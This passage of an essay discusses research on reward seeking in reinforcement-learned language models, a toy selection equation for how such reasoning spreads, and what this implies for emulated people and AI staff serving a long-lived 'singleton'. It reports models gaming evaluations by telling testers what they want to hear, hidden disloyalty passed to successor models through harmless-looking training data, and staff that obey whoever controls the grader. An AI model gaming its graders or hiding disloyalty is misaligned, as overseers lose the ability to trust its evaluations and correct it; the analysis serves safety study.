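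The finding may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This may be because Olmo's training was shorter or less varied than o3's, or because the original result depends on something specific to OpenAI's methods.

Variety matters in a toy model from *Physics of RL*, an online post about when this kind of reasoning should spread. In its simplest form, the model resembles the equation biologists use for natural selection:

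*dp/dt = p(1 − p) · g*

Here *p* is the share of attempts in which the AI reasons about its reward, and *g* is how much better those attempts score than the rest. Suppose *p* starts at one in a million. With only one kind of task, the advantage might multiply the odds by 7.4 before habits specific to that task catch up, leaving *p* at about 7 in a million. If there are more kinds of task, and half of each gain, on a logarithmic scale, carries over to every other kind, *p* ends at about 6% with 10 kinds and above 99.9% with 20.

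A habit that helps a little everywhere can therefore beat habits that each help a lot in one place. This depends on how well each sort of habit carries over. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its developers have checked it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

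### What this suggests about uploads

An upload that enhanced itself by evolutionary search would face a similar danger. If tests of ability reward the copies that best understand the testers, each round could favour copies that tell the testers what they want to hear, in addition to any drift in their values. An uploaded adult would already understand examiners well, and o3 seems to have used this kind of understanding more and more as its training went on.

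But enhancement might not have the sudden, sweeping effects that Betley and colleagues found in language models. A language model has learned to write like millions of different people, so a little training may be enough to make it switch from one character to another. A person has developed a single character over decades and doesn't have millions of others to switch to.

Medicine gives more direct evidence about altered brains. Drugs called dopamine agonists relieve the stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease, but they lead some patients to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. In a 2010 survey of about 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found such problems in 17% of those taking the drugs and 7% of the others. A treatment meant to change how patients moved also changed what some of them wanted. The compulsions usually fade when a patient reduces the dose. An altered upload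 could likewise go back to an earlier copy, but only if it, or someone else with the power to restore that copy, still wanted to.

### What this suggests about AI staff

A singleton could avoid the effects of retraining by never retraining its staff. An AI model can work from a frozen file for years, using notes as its memory. An emulated person can't, because a brain learns by changing its connections, and an emulation with fixed connections, like Eon's fly, couldn't learn. AI staff might therefore keep their values more reliably than emulated staff. The AI staff could still behave differently as their notes grew longer or their work became more unusual, since even a frozen model's behavior depends on its input.

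A singleton that wanted better AI staff would have to train new models, and would probably use the old ones to write the training material. If they all came from the same original model, a hidden disloyalty could pass to the next generation through material that looked harmless to every inspector. Training each generation from a different starting point would block the route that Cloud and colleagues found, but the singleton would lose the advantage of staff whose loyalty it had already tested.

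Staff who had learned to please the grader would create a different danger. They might serve the founders perfectly as long as the founders' rules determined the scores, but anyone who captured the grading system could redirect the whole staff at once without persuading anyone. The founders' values would survive only in the grading system, so the singleton would be only as stable as its control over that system.

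These results come from crude methods used on early systems, and a singleton might have centuries to find better methods, including the transparency tools that Finnveden and colleagues expect. But experiments of this size can't show that any method is safe enough. Højmark and colleagues ran each version of the promise test about 300 times, and a singleton meant to last a million years would need about a million times as many trials without a failure.
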